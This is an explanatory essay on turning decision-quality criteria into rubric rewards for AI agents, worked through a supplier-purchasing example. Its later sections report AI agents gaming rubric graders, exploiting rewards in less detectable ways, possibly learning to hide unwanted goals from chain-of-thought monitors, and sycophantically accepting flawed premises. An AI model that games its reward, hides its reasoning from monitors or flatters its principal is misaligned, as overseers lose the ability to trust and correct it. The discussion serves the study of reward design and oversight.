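# Turning decision-quality criteria into reward rubrics for AI agents

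## Judging decisions apart from outcomes, and rewarding with rubrics

Decision quality is a measure of how well a person or organisation made a decision, given what they could have known at the time and regardless of the outcome. The idea comes from decision analysis, a discipline that developed between engineering and management in the 1960s to help companies and governments choose under uncertainty. Decision analysts judge a decision by how the decider framed the problem, which alternatives and information they used, what they wanted, and how they reasoned from these to a conclusion.

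AI agents now make decisions of the same kind. An agent here is a language model that acts through software, for instance by ordering goods or moving money. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can base the score on what happened after the decision, or can write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good decision, and have a second language model (the grader) score the agent's work against it. The rubric approach combines two bodies of work that developed separately, an older one about managers and a newer one about training language models.

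### Decisions and outcomes

People control their decisions but not the outcomes, as the consultants Spetzler, Winter and Meyer point out in *Decision Quality* (2016). Luck can therefore hide a bad decision, and events nobody could foresee will sometimes make a good one turn out badly. Their *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024) gives the example of someone who drives home after too many drinks and arrives without an accident. The psychologist Ward Edwards, quoted in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), wrote that a decision under uncertainty is a bet, and that its evaluation must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

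A small purchasing problem puts numbers on this. An agent buys for a manufacturer, which is its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it decides), and it needs parts by Friday. Supplier A charges 40,000 and has a 20% chance of delivering late, in which case the delay costs a further 60,000. Supplier B charges 50,000 and is never late. The expected cost of an option is the average of its possible costs, each weighted by its probability:

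A: 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 52,000

B: 50,000

For a principal that cares only about average cost, B is better by 2,000. Decision theorists would call this difference the expected loss from choosing A. Yet A arrives on time in 80% of cases, and when it does, the firm pays 10,000 less than it would have paid B. A grader who looked only at the final bill would therefore mark the worse decision as the right one in those 80% of cases.

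The right choice here depends on the size of the stakes, which is easy to overlook. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, uses "resulting", poker players' unflattering term for judging a play by how the hand turned out. But the guide also describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. By this rule, the firm in the supplier problem would choose A. The rule is sound only when a win and a loss are about the same size, and choosing A over B saves the firm 10,000 if A delivers on time but costs it an extra 50,000 if A is late.

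Over enough orders the averages would show B's advantage, but it takes a great many. A's cost has two possible values 60,000 apart, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

60,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 60,000 × 0.4 = 24,000.

The average cost of n independent orders has a standard error of 24,000/√n, which is roughly how far an observed average tends to lie from the true one. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors. B's cost never varies, so the condition is

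2 × 24,000/√n = 2,000,

which gives √n = 24 and n = 576. A firm that placed one such order a week would need about eleven years, with A's reliability unchanged throughout. Shorter runs mislead often. After ten orders with A there is a 38% chance that its average cost lies below B's, and after a hundred the chance is still about 19%. The reason is that the choice turns on whether A is late more or less than one time in six (10,000 divided by 60,000), and nobody can tell 20% from 17% on a handful of deliveries.

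Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes carry some information. The outcomes of many similar decisions can improve the decider's probability estimates, much as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck of cards reveal its make-up, but the outcome of a single decision cannot. An outcome may also hint at what the decider knew, if the judge has no better way to find out. A judge who already has all the information the decider had should ignore the outcome.

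Baron and Hershey found that people rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although every other detail was identical. Across seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70. The sample was small, but the design probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. In the same series of experiments, participants who were asked whether outcomes ought to matter agreed that they ought not to.

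The argument applies to language models with little change. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies models choosing which insurance claims to examine first. Helzner argues that an answer key of realised outcomes "measures the wrong thing", because the result depends on how the uncertainty happened to resolve. He accepts that such a key would work under strong assumptions, for example that the decider has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. A key of correct choices from experts avoids the problem of luck, but it is expensive, and it depends on which experts are used, because they disagree. The remaining option is to state explicitly what good decision-making consists of and check the decider against that. Practitioners state their criteria in words, while Helzner's is mathematical: choices should follow expected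 utility, the average worth of the possible results to the decider.

### The six elements

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named decision analysis in 1964. He held from early on that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome, and he repeated this half a century later in Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memoir by former students and colleagues, Howard was teaching a seminar at General Electric when a participant asked whether any of it would help with a decision about nuclear waste. He said of course it would, then spent the night wondering how. He used the term "decision analysis" for the link between statistical theory and such problems.

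At first the scheme had three parts: what we want, what we can do and what we know. Strategic Decisions Group's *The Clarity Test* describes them as a three-legged stool. Howard, Spetzler and two colleagues founded the consultancy in 1981. One of its clients, Myron Tribus, had embraced the quality movement in manufacturing, and he pressed the consultants about their practice. They came to accept that an organisation can see the best action clearly without being committed to taking it. The name "decision quality" dates from this widening of the idea.

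In the version from Spetzler and colleagues' 2016 book, a decision has six elements. The frame defines the problem, including what is in scope and what to take as given. The alternatives are the available courses of action, which should differ in ways that matter. Information is what the decider knows or believes about things outside their control, with probabilities where the future is uncertain. Values are what the decider wants, including how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Reasoning combines these to find the alternative that gives the most of what the decider wants. Commitment to action is the readiness to carry out the choice.

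All of them appear even in the small supplier problem. The agent could frame its task as choosing between two quotations or as keeping a production line running after Friday, and only the second frame makes it natural to ask whether some parts could come from each supplier. The 20% is information that somebody had to obtain. Caring only about average cost is a value judgment, and a firm that one late delivery could bankrupt would not make it. The reasoning is the sum that produced 52,000, and it is much easier than the other parts.

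Practitioners score each element from 0 to 100% and treat the six as links in a chain, so the weakest one sets the quality of the whole decision. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), a one-page form for rating a decision before making it, defines 100% as the point at which further improvement would cost more than it gains. Bickel's teaching slides, *Decision Quality* (2020), use the same definition. The rule penalises too much work as well as too little. Learning that A will be punctual could save the purchasing agent at most the 10,000 difference in price, so an inquiry into A's reliability that cost 10,000 could not pay for itself on this order, however thorough. The rule can be hard to apply, because a judge has to estimate what the missing work would have been worth.

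The evidence that the method improves results is weaker than its reputation suggests. Spetzler and colleagues claim that the strategy it produces is often twice as valuable as the one a company would otherwise have chosen, but they sell training in the method, and the figure comes from their own experience with clients. The elements are still useful because they break the evaluation of a decision into questions that someone can answer without waiting for the outcome.

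The case for including commitment to action in an agent's rubric is weaker than the case for the other elements. It was included as an element because, in organisations, the people who decide are often not the people who carry the decision out, and Spetzler and colleagues name the hand-off between them as a frequent source of failure. Their remedy is to involve the implementers early, so that they understand the choice and feel some ownership of it. Strategic Decisions Group's *The Fundamentals of Decision Quality* similarly defines decision quality as decision analysis plus getting the important parties to agree.

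A purchasing agent that sends the order itself has no hand-off and no colleagues to win over. For this element, the only remaining question is whether the order matches the choice the agent reached in its reasoning, which can be checked in the log of its actions. If the agent only advises and a manager places the order, there is again a hand-off and someone to win over. Decision analysts have also begun to think about such systems. The foreword to the second edition of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, by Parnell, Bresnick and colleagues (2025), proposes the name "Meta Decision Analysis" for design decisions about systems that will make their own decisions.

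### Rewards that a program can check

Training an agent to decide well is one such design problem, and the usual method is reinforcement learning. Howard contributed to that method too, by devising policy iteration as a doctoral student. The procedure measures how well a rule for acting performs, improves the rule and repeats. His former colleagues at Stanford MS&E count it among the foundations of reinforcement learning.

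In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on questions in medicine and science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. A second model gave each answer a score, which served as the reward. An algorithm then adjusted the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The process then repeated with another batch of questions.

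The method is most dependable when a program can compute the reward. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with the known answer, and in coding, it runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

A program can also read the final cost of a purchase from the accounts, but that cost depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer simulates the supplier problem and uses the cost as an outcome reward, with a lower cost earning more. In one batch of 16 rollouts (complete attempts at the task), eight choose A and eight choose B. The orders with A will be cheaper on average if no more than one of them is late, which happens in about half of such batches, and the update will then push the agent towards A, the worse supplier. Over many thousands of simulated orders these errors cancel and the agent learns to prefer B, but a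 real firm does not place thousands of identical orders. If the developer instead gave one point for the cheaper result and nothing otherwise, no amount of training would teach the agent to prefer B, because A would earn the point 80% of the time.

When the 20% and the 60,000 are given, a program can do even better by computing the two expected costs and rewarding the choice of B directly. Few real purchases come with those figures, so the agent has to find A's delivery record, judge whether last year's record is a good guide to this week, ask what an idle production line costs, and perhaps think of a third supplier. No simple program can check whether the agent did these things well.

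### Rubrics in place of programs

Developers faced the same obstacle long before they considered purchasing, in any task where a good answer has several virtues and no single correct form. They usually collected people's preferences between pairs of answers, trained a model to predict them, and used the prediction as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues object that such reward models need large numbers of comparisons and learn to reward superficial features, such as length or certain formatting. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that the result is a single number that doesn't show why one answer scored higher than another.

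A rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit. Gunjal and colleagues gave each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 items and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They wanted every item to make sense by itself, so that a grader could check it without specialist knowledge. In one version of their method, the grader marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) uses the simplest form of this method, with all criteria weighted equally.

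In their survey, Shan and Shao trace the approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judged answers by one fixed set of written principles. Later researchers wrote separate criteria for each question, and by 2026 several groups were using rubrics to train agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Shan and Shao favor rubrics because people can read them and can steer models by adding criteria or changing their weights. This is convenient for a firm that wants its agent to respect a spending limit or check a supplier's record.

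*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based grading, notes in a footnote that rubric rewards are interpretable but, unlike programmatic checks, "not deterministically verifiable". A test suite gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, but a rubric grader reads prose, and Shan and Shao warn that the wording and layout of a criterion can shift the scores. They also warn that models can learn to satisfy the language of a rubric without doing what its writer intended. For example, an agent could come to write "I considered several alternatives" in every report because the phrase earns a mark.

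A further difficulty is that decisions under uncertainty, unlike most medical questions, may have no reference answer to base a rubric on. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert knowledge, and rubrics drafted without those answers worked less well. The eventual bill for a purchase next Friday can't serve as the reference answer, for the reasons Baron and Hershey gave.

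The elements of decision quality could fill the gap, since they describe what a good decision contains without naming the winning option in advance. A rubric for the purchasing agent might give marks for obtaining A's delivery record before relying on a figure for lateness, and for weighting the cost of a delay by its probability. The grader would look for these steps in the decision record, which holds the task, the agent's actions, the evidence it obtained and the reasons it gave. The total is a process score, which measures how the agent made the decision. An agent that did this work and chose B would earn the same score whether A's lorry would have arrived on Thursday or the following Tuesday.

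## What the grader is allowed to see

A grader can score only what it reads, so a developer has to decide what goes in the decision record before writing any criteria. If the record is short, the grader has to guess how the agent reached its choice. A fuller record may reveal the outcome, or may lead to rewarding text that the agent would otherwise have no reason to make impressive.

### From the final answer to the private reasoning

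The shortest possible record of the purchasing agent's work is its final answer, "order from B". If a program has already computed the two expected costs, the grader can mark the choice right or wrong from that answer alone. But the answer shows little about how the agent decided, since an agent that always picks the more expensive quotation would give the same one.

A grader can learn more from many final answers than from one. Helzner fits a statistical model to a long series of choices and estimates a sensitivity parameter, which is zero when the choices ignore expected utility and rises as they come closer to always picking the best option. The method assumes nothing about how the decider made its choices. In Helzner's simulations, choices under uncertainty gave a good estimate of this parameter but revealed little about the decider's beliefs and values, because many combinations of the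 two fit the same choices. In the supplier problem, for example, an agent that puts A's chance of being late at 20% and the cost of a delay at 60,000 expects A to cost 52,000, and so does an agent that puts them at 10% and 120,000. Both order from B, and a grader who sees only the orders cannot tell which agent's estimates are right.

With a log of actions and tool results, the grader can also see which searches the agent ran, which files it opened and what they contained. The software around the agent writes the log, so the agent can't earn marks for a search it never made. The grader can check whether the agent opened A's delivery record before ordering, and whether it asked a third supplier for a quote. The grader still can't be sure how the agent used what it found, because an agent can open a file and ignore it.

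To judge the research, the grader also needs a list of the sources the agent could have consulted and the resources each would have required. The list should leave out the contents of sources the agent did not open. Suppose the agent skipped a file showing that A has lost half its drivers. Whether the agent should have looked depends on what it could have expected to find, and a grader who has read the file will struggle to judge that fairly.

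A structured statement can supply the interpretation that the log lacks. Before acting, the agent fills in a short form with the problem as it understands it, the alternatives, the probabilities and their sources, what the principal cares about, and the reason for the choice. The grader can then see the 20% and the 60,000 separately and check the arithmetic. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting agent keeps similar notes, with its current probabilities, its evidence and the questions still to research. Because the agent knows the form will be graded, it may write what it expects to score well instead of its actual reasoning.

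The fullest record would include the agent's chain of thought, the private working text that a reasoning model produces before it answers. It may contain an alternative that the agent dropped, a doubt missing from the form, or a remark that graders like to see three suppliers. Developers also value it for catching cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers write that agents found more complex and less detectable ways to exploit their rewards as the company scaled up reinforcement learning, and that checking by hand is unlikely to keep pace.

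### Hiding the outcome

The record should not show the grader how the decision turned out. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with medical cases and monetary gambles, knowing the outcome tended to affect how participants judged a decision. In the gambles, participants also thought better of a decision when the rejected option turned out badly. An outcome-blind record should therefore leave out what happened to B's deliveries as well as A's.

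Telling the grader to ignore the outcome may not be enough, since people show outcome bias even while disapproving of it. Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing the result makes the arguments on one side of the choice more salient. If so, the result affects the judgment before the judge can discount it.

Language-model graders may share the bias, since they were trained on text written by people who judge decisions by their results, but ratings from undergraduates cannot establish its size in a grader. A developer can measure it by having the grader score the same record once with a good result and once with a bad one, then comparing the scores. Leaving the result out is simpler than relying on the grader to ignore it.

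The obvious place to cut the purchasing agent's record is just before it places the order. An agent that buys every week needs a separate cut for each order, because a late delivery in the first week is an outcome of the first order but also information the agent can use when placing the second. A decision to wait is harder to locate in the record because no action marks it. If the agent delays the order until B sells out, the grader should judge the delay on what the agent could have known while B's offer was open.

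Information about results can leak into a record even if the record stops at the decision time. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, count a forecast as admissible only if it rests on information from before the decision time, and they describe two ways of breaking this rule. One is feature leakage, in which the inputs include later data. For example, a developer who replays a purchase from last March might give the agent a web search that returns an April article about a strike at A. Filtering by date helps, but it can miss later information because websites update old pages without changing the date. The search tool has to withhold the article, because by the time anyone trims the record, the agent has already used it.

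The outcome can also leak through the model's original training data, which is called parametric leakage. Xu and colleagues write about forecasters, but a grader can have the same problem. If its training data covered the strike, that can influence its grade even when the record contains no hint of the strike. Live decisions, whose results nobody knows yet, avoid this, and so do simulations with invented suppliers.

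The agent's own summary is a third source of leaks. An agent that writes its account after the delivery tends to mention the result, or to call a supplier "reliable" because it delivered. Collecting the account before the agent acts and preventing later edits fixes this. Chai and colleagues also give the lowest possible reward to any stretch of work in which their grader finds outcome leakage.

Information about the outcome can also leak from outside the record in two ways. If a firm sends only its late deliveries for grading, the grader can infer that a delivery was late from receiving the case. If someone adds the criterion "checked for strikes" to the rubric after a strike, the outcome influences the score even though the grader never reads about it.

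### The conflict over private reasoning

The most direct way to score the agent's reasoning would be to read its chain of thought. This could reveal that the agent had settled on B before opening any file. Chai and colleagues partly do this, with a grader that reads the agent's visible reasoning steps and its searches.

Training makes higher-scoring reasoning more common whether or not that reasoning affects the agent's choice. An agent could learn to write a careful comparison of the suppliers and then place the order it would have placed anyway. The criterion would then stop measuring reasoning, and the chain of thought would stop being useful to anyone looking for misconduct.

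OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives early guidelines for the safety evidence a developer should assemble before continuing to train a frontier model by reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see this reasoning.

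Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed.

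These accidents give some evidence of how much harm the practice does. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses a draft of the findings. OpenAI had shown that graders gave much the same scores with and without the reasoning, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

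Seeing the reasoning could still have a small effect that went undetected. The graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research points out that two such graders might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could miss a 1% effect. In a very large training run, even a weak effect might teach a model to stop mentioning something it rarely mentions, such as a goal it shouldn't have, without changing the general measure of monitorability.

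This offers little reassurance to a developer who wants a reasoning criterion, because the affected grader scored only 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and access to the reasoning did not measurably change its scores. A reasoning criterion would apply to every rollout, and its scores would depend on the reasoning by design.

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader only partly protects it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and warns against focusing too much on this safeguard. For example, an agent rewarded for forms that list three suppliers may start listing three suppliers in its private reasoning too.

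### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its choice, even when the reasoning isn't rewarded. Xu and colleagues caution that an agent's steps can read coherently and still not support its conclusion. They add that this mismatch is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the right answer when the agent makes its forecast. The same problem arises in purchasing decisions.

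Researchers at OpenAI and three universities tested whether models can shape their reasoning on purpose. They told more than 13 models how to reason, for example by asking them to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most models stayed below 10%. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had broken this rule and then used the word four more times. The same models succeeded 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the instructions concerned their final output.

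OpenAI regards today's reasoning as generally easy to monitor. For grading, the gap between reasoning and output matters more. A submitted form is output, so a model can tailor it to a rubric more easily than it can tailor its chain of thought. The chain of thought is therefore probably the more candid source, as long as nobody rewards it. But the test measures control rather than honesty. A model that cannot avoid a word on request may still leave out the real reason for a choice if it never put that reason into words.

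The advantage may also shrink. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), from OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The earlier study found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut control by more than a factor of ten, so the effect seems to depend on the training. The OpenAI team also found that models with better basic language prediction reason better without writing anything down. The team expects monitoring to become harder as models improve, but acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies. If an agent compares two expected costs without writing out its reasoning, the grader has no record of that comparison to read, whatever the developer's policy.

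### Checking a statement against the log

A developer can score an agent's reasoning without the chain of thought by grading its form and checking the form against the log. The purchasing agent does its research and fills in the form, and the software locks the form before it allows an order. A program checks that every source on the form appears in the log and repeats the arithmetic. The grader reads the form and the log up to the moment the form was locked, and judges whether the evidence supports the figures. After the order goes out, the program compares it with the choice on the form, but the grader sees nothing that happens after the order. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts to keep them intact for investigations. Write-once storage would also suit the form and the log.

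Suppose the form gives A a 20% chance of being late and cites 9 late deliveries out of 45. The grader can find the file in the log and count them. The agent gets no credit for just saying that it considered several alternatives. If the form mentions a third supplier but the log contains no enquiry about one, the agent gets no credit for investigating it.

This arrangement is a proposal. Chai and colleagues' system also combines structured notes with a record of searches, but their grader reads reasoning steps too, so their results cannot show how much worse a grader would perform without those steps.

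The checks would catch invented evidence and bad arithmetic, but they could not show that the stated reasons produced the choice. An agent that had settled on B from the start could open the same file, do the same sum and submit an accurate form. The log also omits what the agent already knew from its original training and any alternative it thought of and dropped without a search.

In a simulation, the developer can look for some of these cases by changing the evidence and rerunning the task. If the file now lists 2 late deliveries out of 40, A's chance of being late falls to 5% and its expected cost to 43,000, so an agent that was acting on the delivery record should switch to A. If it stays with B and offers a new justification, it probably wasn't acting on the old one. This test needs only the agent's choices, so it doesn't reward private reasoning. But it can reveal only the influences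 that the developer thinks to vary, and a firm cannot rerun a real purchase.

The chain of thought can still go to a separate monitor whose verdicts are not used in the reward. The monitor might detect that an agent picked B first and looked for reasons afterwards. But it is hard to keep the monitor fully separate from training. If the developer discards every rollout the monitor flags and trains on the rest, training again favours reasoning that passes the monitor.

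## Criteria for the frame, the information and the reasoning

Once the purchasing agent has locked its form and the software has saved the log, the grader needs to know what to look for in them. "Information" is too broad to score directly, so the grader needs a criterion, which is one question it can answer from the record, and anchors that describe what earns each score.

Decision analysts have written anchors for people rating their own decisions. A 2019 checklist by Spetzler and colleagues for the Decision Education Foundation describes three points on the scale for each element. For information, 0% means having very little of what one should have, 50% means having plenty but missing something in one or two important areas, and 100% means being sure one has everything worth getting, with the agreement of people one respects. Reasoning gets the top score if the explanation makes sense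 to people who see things differently. An honest person can use these descriptions, but an agent in training could satisfy them by sounding sure of itself. Its anchors should therefore describe things the grader can find in the record, such as a source, a calculation or a phone call.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has anchors closer to this. It tests assistants whose stored notes about a user contradict each other. For example, the notes might support either abstaining or drinking moderately this evening, depending on whether the user has an early start tomorrow, which the request doesn't mention. The grader scores five dimensions from 0 to 4 and must quote the text that decided each score. For seeking clarification, an assistant earns 2 if it asks about something related but not decisive, 3 if it asks directly about the missing circumstance,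 and 4 if it also explains how the answer would change its recommendation.

Two people who scored 556 records with this rubric gave identical scores 59% of the time and came within one point of each other 86% of the time. The criteria proposed here for the purchasing agent use only 0, 1 and 2, which leaves fewer borderline cases for scorers to disagree on but also hides some differences between good answers.

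### The frame

An agent that acts for a principal receives most of the frame, including the purpose and scope of the decision, in its instructions. Suppose the firm asks for 1,000 parts by Friday, from an approved supplier, to keep a production line running. The agent could still get the frame wrong by dropping a requirement and looking only for the cheapest quotation, by inventing a requirement such as a preference for local firms, or by going beyond the scope and redesigning the product. The Decision Education Foundation's *Process for Making Quality Decisions* recommends starting with the frame, because the other steps may be useless if the frame is wrong.

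The clearest evidence of the frame is the problem statement on the agent's form, but the log also provides evidence. For example, an agent that writes "by Friday" on the form and then requests quotations for the following Wednesday is working on a different problem from the one it stated.

A weak criterion would be "the agent understood the problem". Almost any fluent summary would pass. A more usable version is "the agent worked on the problem it was given, within its deadline and other limits, and dealt with any gap or contradiction that could affect the choice":

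- **0:** The agent dropped, changed or invented a requirement in a way that could affect the choice.
- **1:** It kept every requirement but overlooked a gap or contradiction that could affect the choice.
- **2:** It kept every requirement, and it settled any such gap or contradiction from an authoritative source or raised it with the principal before ordering.

Gaps are common in real instructions. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver within a maximum lead time, but the person who delegated the task never stated the maximum. A search returns six documents. If the search succeeds, one of them contains the binding requirement, and the rest are decoys, including drafts, superseded revisions and requirements for other purchases. An agent that took the maximum from a superseded revision would score 0 on the frame, however carefully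 it then compared the suppliers.

Contradictions are harder for models to handle because they tend to go along with what a manager tells them. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four models business cases with planted flaws. One company wanted "broad market adoption" for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, but defined this as 100 users in the first month. Three of the four models made a recommendation without questioning the target. In another case, management wanted to move half of its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100%. Two models objected outright, one noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and one complied. The test included only one case for each type of flaw, so it can't rank the models, but it shows that an agent can accept an impossible frame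 and still reason fluently from it.

The grader is also a language model and may accept the same flawed premise, in which case it will give the agent full marks. In a simulation, the developer can prevent this by telling the grader which gap or contradiction the task contains. Yang and colleagues similarly give their graders a hidden note of the missing information to use only when scoring clarification. Graders may also reward an agent for copying the instruction onto the form word for word, so they need to compare the form with what the agent went on to do.

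Clarifying the frame seems to improve the work that follows. When management experts answered clarifying questions about the cases, the average score for keeping to the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. A language model assigned these scores. Part of the increase may also be because the clarified tasks stated constraints that the originals left vague.

### The information

Spetzler and colleagues call information useful if it could influence the choice between alternatives. Decision analysts measure this usefulness as the value of information, which *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1966. The measure distinguishes how much someone has learned from how much that knowledge helps them decide.

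Suppose the purchasing agent can make a call, at a cost of 500, that reveals for certain whether A will be late. If A will be on time, the agent orders from A for 40,000. If not, it orders from B for 50,000. Its expected cost with the call is

0.8 × 40,000 + 0.2 × 50,000 + 500 = 42,500.

Without the call, the agent's best option is B at 50,000, so the call saves 7,500 on average. It would be worth making at any price below 8,000.

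The agent could instead ask the production manager a question that sounds just as relevant, whether an idle line costs 60,000 or 70,000. The answer has no value for this decision, because A's expected cost would be 52,000 or 54,000 and the agent would order from B either way.

"Gathered enough information" is a weak criterion because an agent could meet it by asking about the idle line, or by reading thirty pages about A's history. "Checked the one fact that would change the choice of supplier" gives the grader something definite to find:

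- **0:** The agent ordered without looking into A's punctuality, or used a figure for it that has no source in the log.
- **1:** It consulted a relevant source, such as A's delivery record, but did not make the call, or it made the call and also paid for inquiries that could not change the choice.
- **2:** It made the call, having noted beforehand which supplier it would choose on each answer, and stopped when no further inquiry could pay for itself.

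The advance note is adapted from Yang and colleagues' top anchor for clarification. An agent that writes "if A is on time, order from A; if not, from B" before the call has shown that the answer affects its choice, and it cannot have invented the reason afterwards. Current models seem to need this incentive, since clarification was the lowest-scoring dimension for all five models Yang and colleagues tested, even though the models were fairly good at noticing that the notes conflicted.

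The grader also has to consider whether the source could know the answer. Suppose A's dispatcher is right only 90% of the time, whether or not the delivery will be late. The agent hears "on time" in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and in 2 of those 74 the parts arrive late. An agent that follows the dispatcher's answer has an expected cost of

0.74 × 40,000 + 0.02 × 60,000 + 0.26 × 50,000 + 500 = 44,300.

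The call is still worth its price. But if a salesperson at A promises punctuality to everyone, the promise gives the agent no information, and the agent should order from B at a total cost of 50,500.

The agent can use the same method to decide when to stop inquiring. After a reassuring answer from the dispatcher, A has a 2.7% chance of being late (2 in 74). A second inquiry that settled the matter would save 50,000 in those cases, or about 1,350 on average, so the agent should not spend 2,000 on it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into agents that decide whether to question their users by weighing the expected gain from an answer against the burden on the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

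In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a test of when searching is worthwhile, estimating the gain from a search mattered more than estimating its cost. At one price for computing, a rule that estimated the gain separately for each query beat the best fixed policy by 2.48 points. Estimating only the cost for each query gave an improvement of 0.68 points, which could have been chance, and adding cost estimates to the gain estimates made almost no difference. This suggests giving more weight in grading to whether the agent understood what an inquiry could change than to whether it estimated the inquiry's cost exactly.

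Agents are not yet good at finding the missing facts that would change a decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks in which an operator held facts missing from the records. In one task, the first of two vehicles had to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changed the best routes. The second had to return by 10:40, which sounds equally important but did not change them. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that did not. On 17 larger tasks, even this small preference disappeared. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions per task on this larger set but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the best plan.

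Tang and colleagues identify the important facts by computation. For each fact, their software compares the problem with and without it and finds the plan whose worst result across the two is least bad. The fact's regret is how much worse that result is than the best choice. In the supplier problem, the plan is to order from B, which costs 25% more than the best choice if A would have been on time. Ordering from A could cost twice as much as the best choice. The regret of not knowing whether A will be late is therefore 0.25, while the regret of not knowing the exact cost of an idle line is zero. The calculation is convenient because it needs no probabilities, but without them it cannot show whether a call is worth 500.

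Whether a fact matters can also depend on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it changed the best plan once the other facts were known. The same is true of the cost of an idle line. If no call is possible and A's record implies a 15% chance of lateness, A is the better choice when a delay costs 60,000 (49,000 in total) but the worse one when it costs 70,000 (50,500). The grader should therefore judge each inquiry by what the agent knew at the time.

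A grader is likely to misapply this criterion by rewarding the amount of searching, since a log with twenty searches looks diligent. Outcome bias can also return, because the log has to include the answer to the call. If A says it will be late, the agent orders from B, as it would have done without calling, and the 500 appears wasted. This will happen in 20% of cases even if the agent is right to call every time, so the grader should score the call on what it could have revealed.

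In a simulation, a developer can measure what an inquiry contributed. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) return an agent to a saved point, try both the action it chose and an alternative, and let the same agent finish the task after each. The difference between the final scores estimates the value of the chosen action. They developed the method partly because a step can look reasonable without affecting the result. A small model trained this way gave correct and fully supported answers to 56.7% of one set of multi-step questions, 4.2 percentage points more than when it was trained with a rival method that had the same access to replays.

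Those questions have fixed answers, but the value of the call depends on whether A is on time. A single replay would show a gain of 9,500 if A is on time and a loss of 500 if A is late. The developer would have to average over many replays to find the true figure, 0.8 × 9,500 − 0.2 × 500 = 7,500.

### The reasoning

In the decision record, the reasoning appears as the figures on the form, the comparison the agent made with them, and the order it placed.

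"The reasoning is clear and logical" is a tempting criterion, but a grader could apply it to this: "A is 80% likely to be on time and is 10,000 cheaper, so A is the sensible choice." The sentence is clear and both of its facts are true, but it leaves out the 60,000. A better criterion is "the agent chose the option that its own probabilities and stakes favour":

- **0:** The agent's figures favour a different option, or it gave no reason that bears on the choice.
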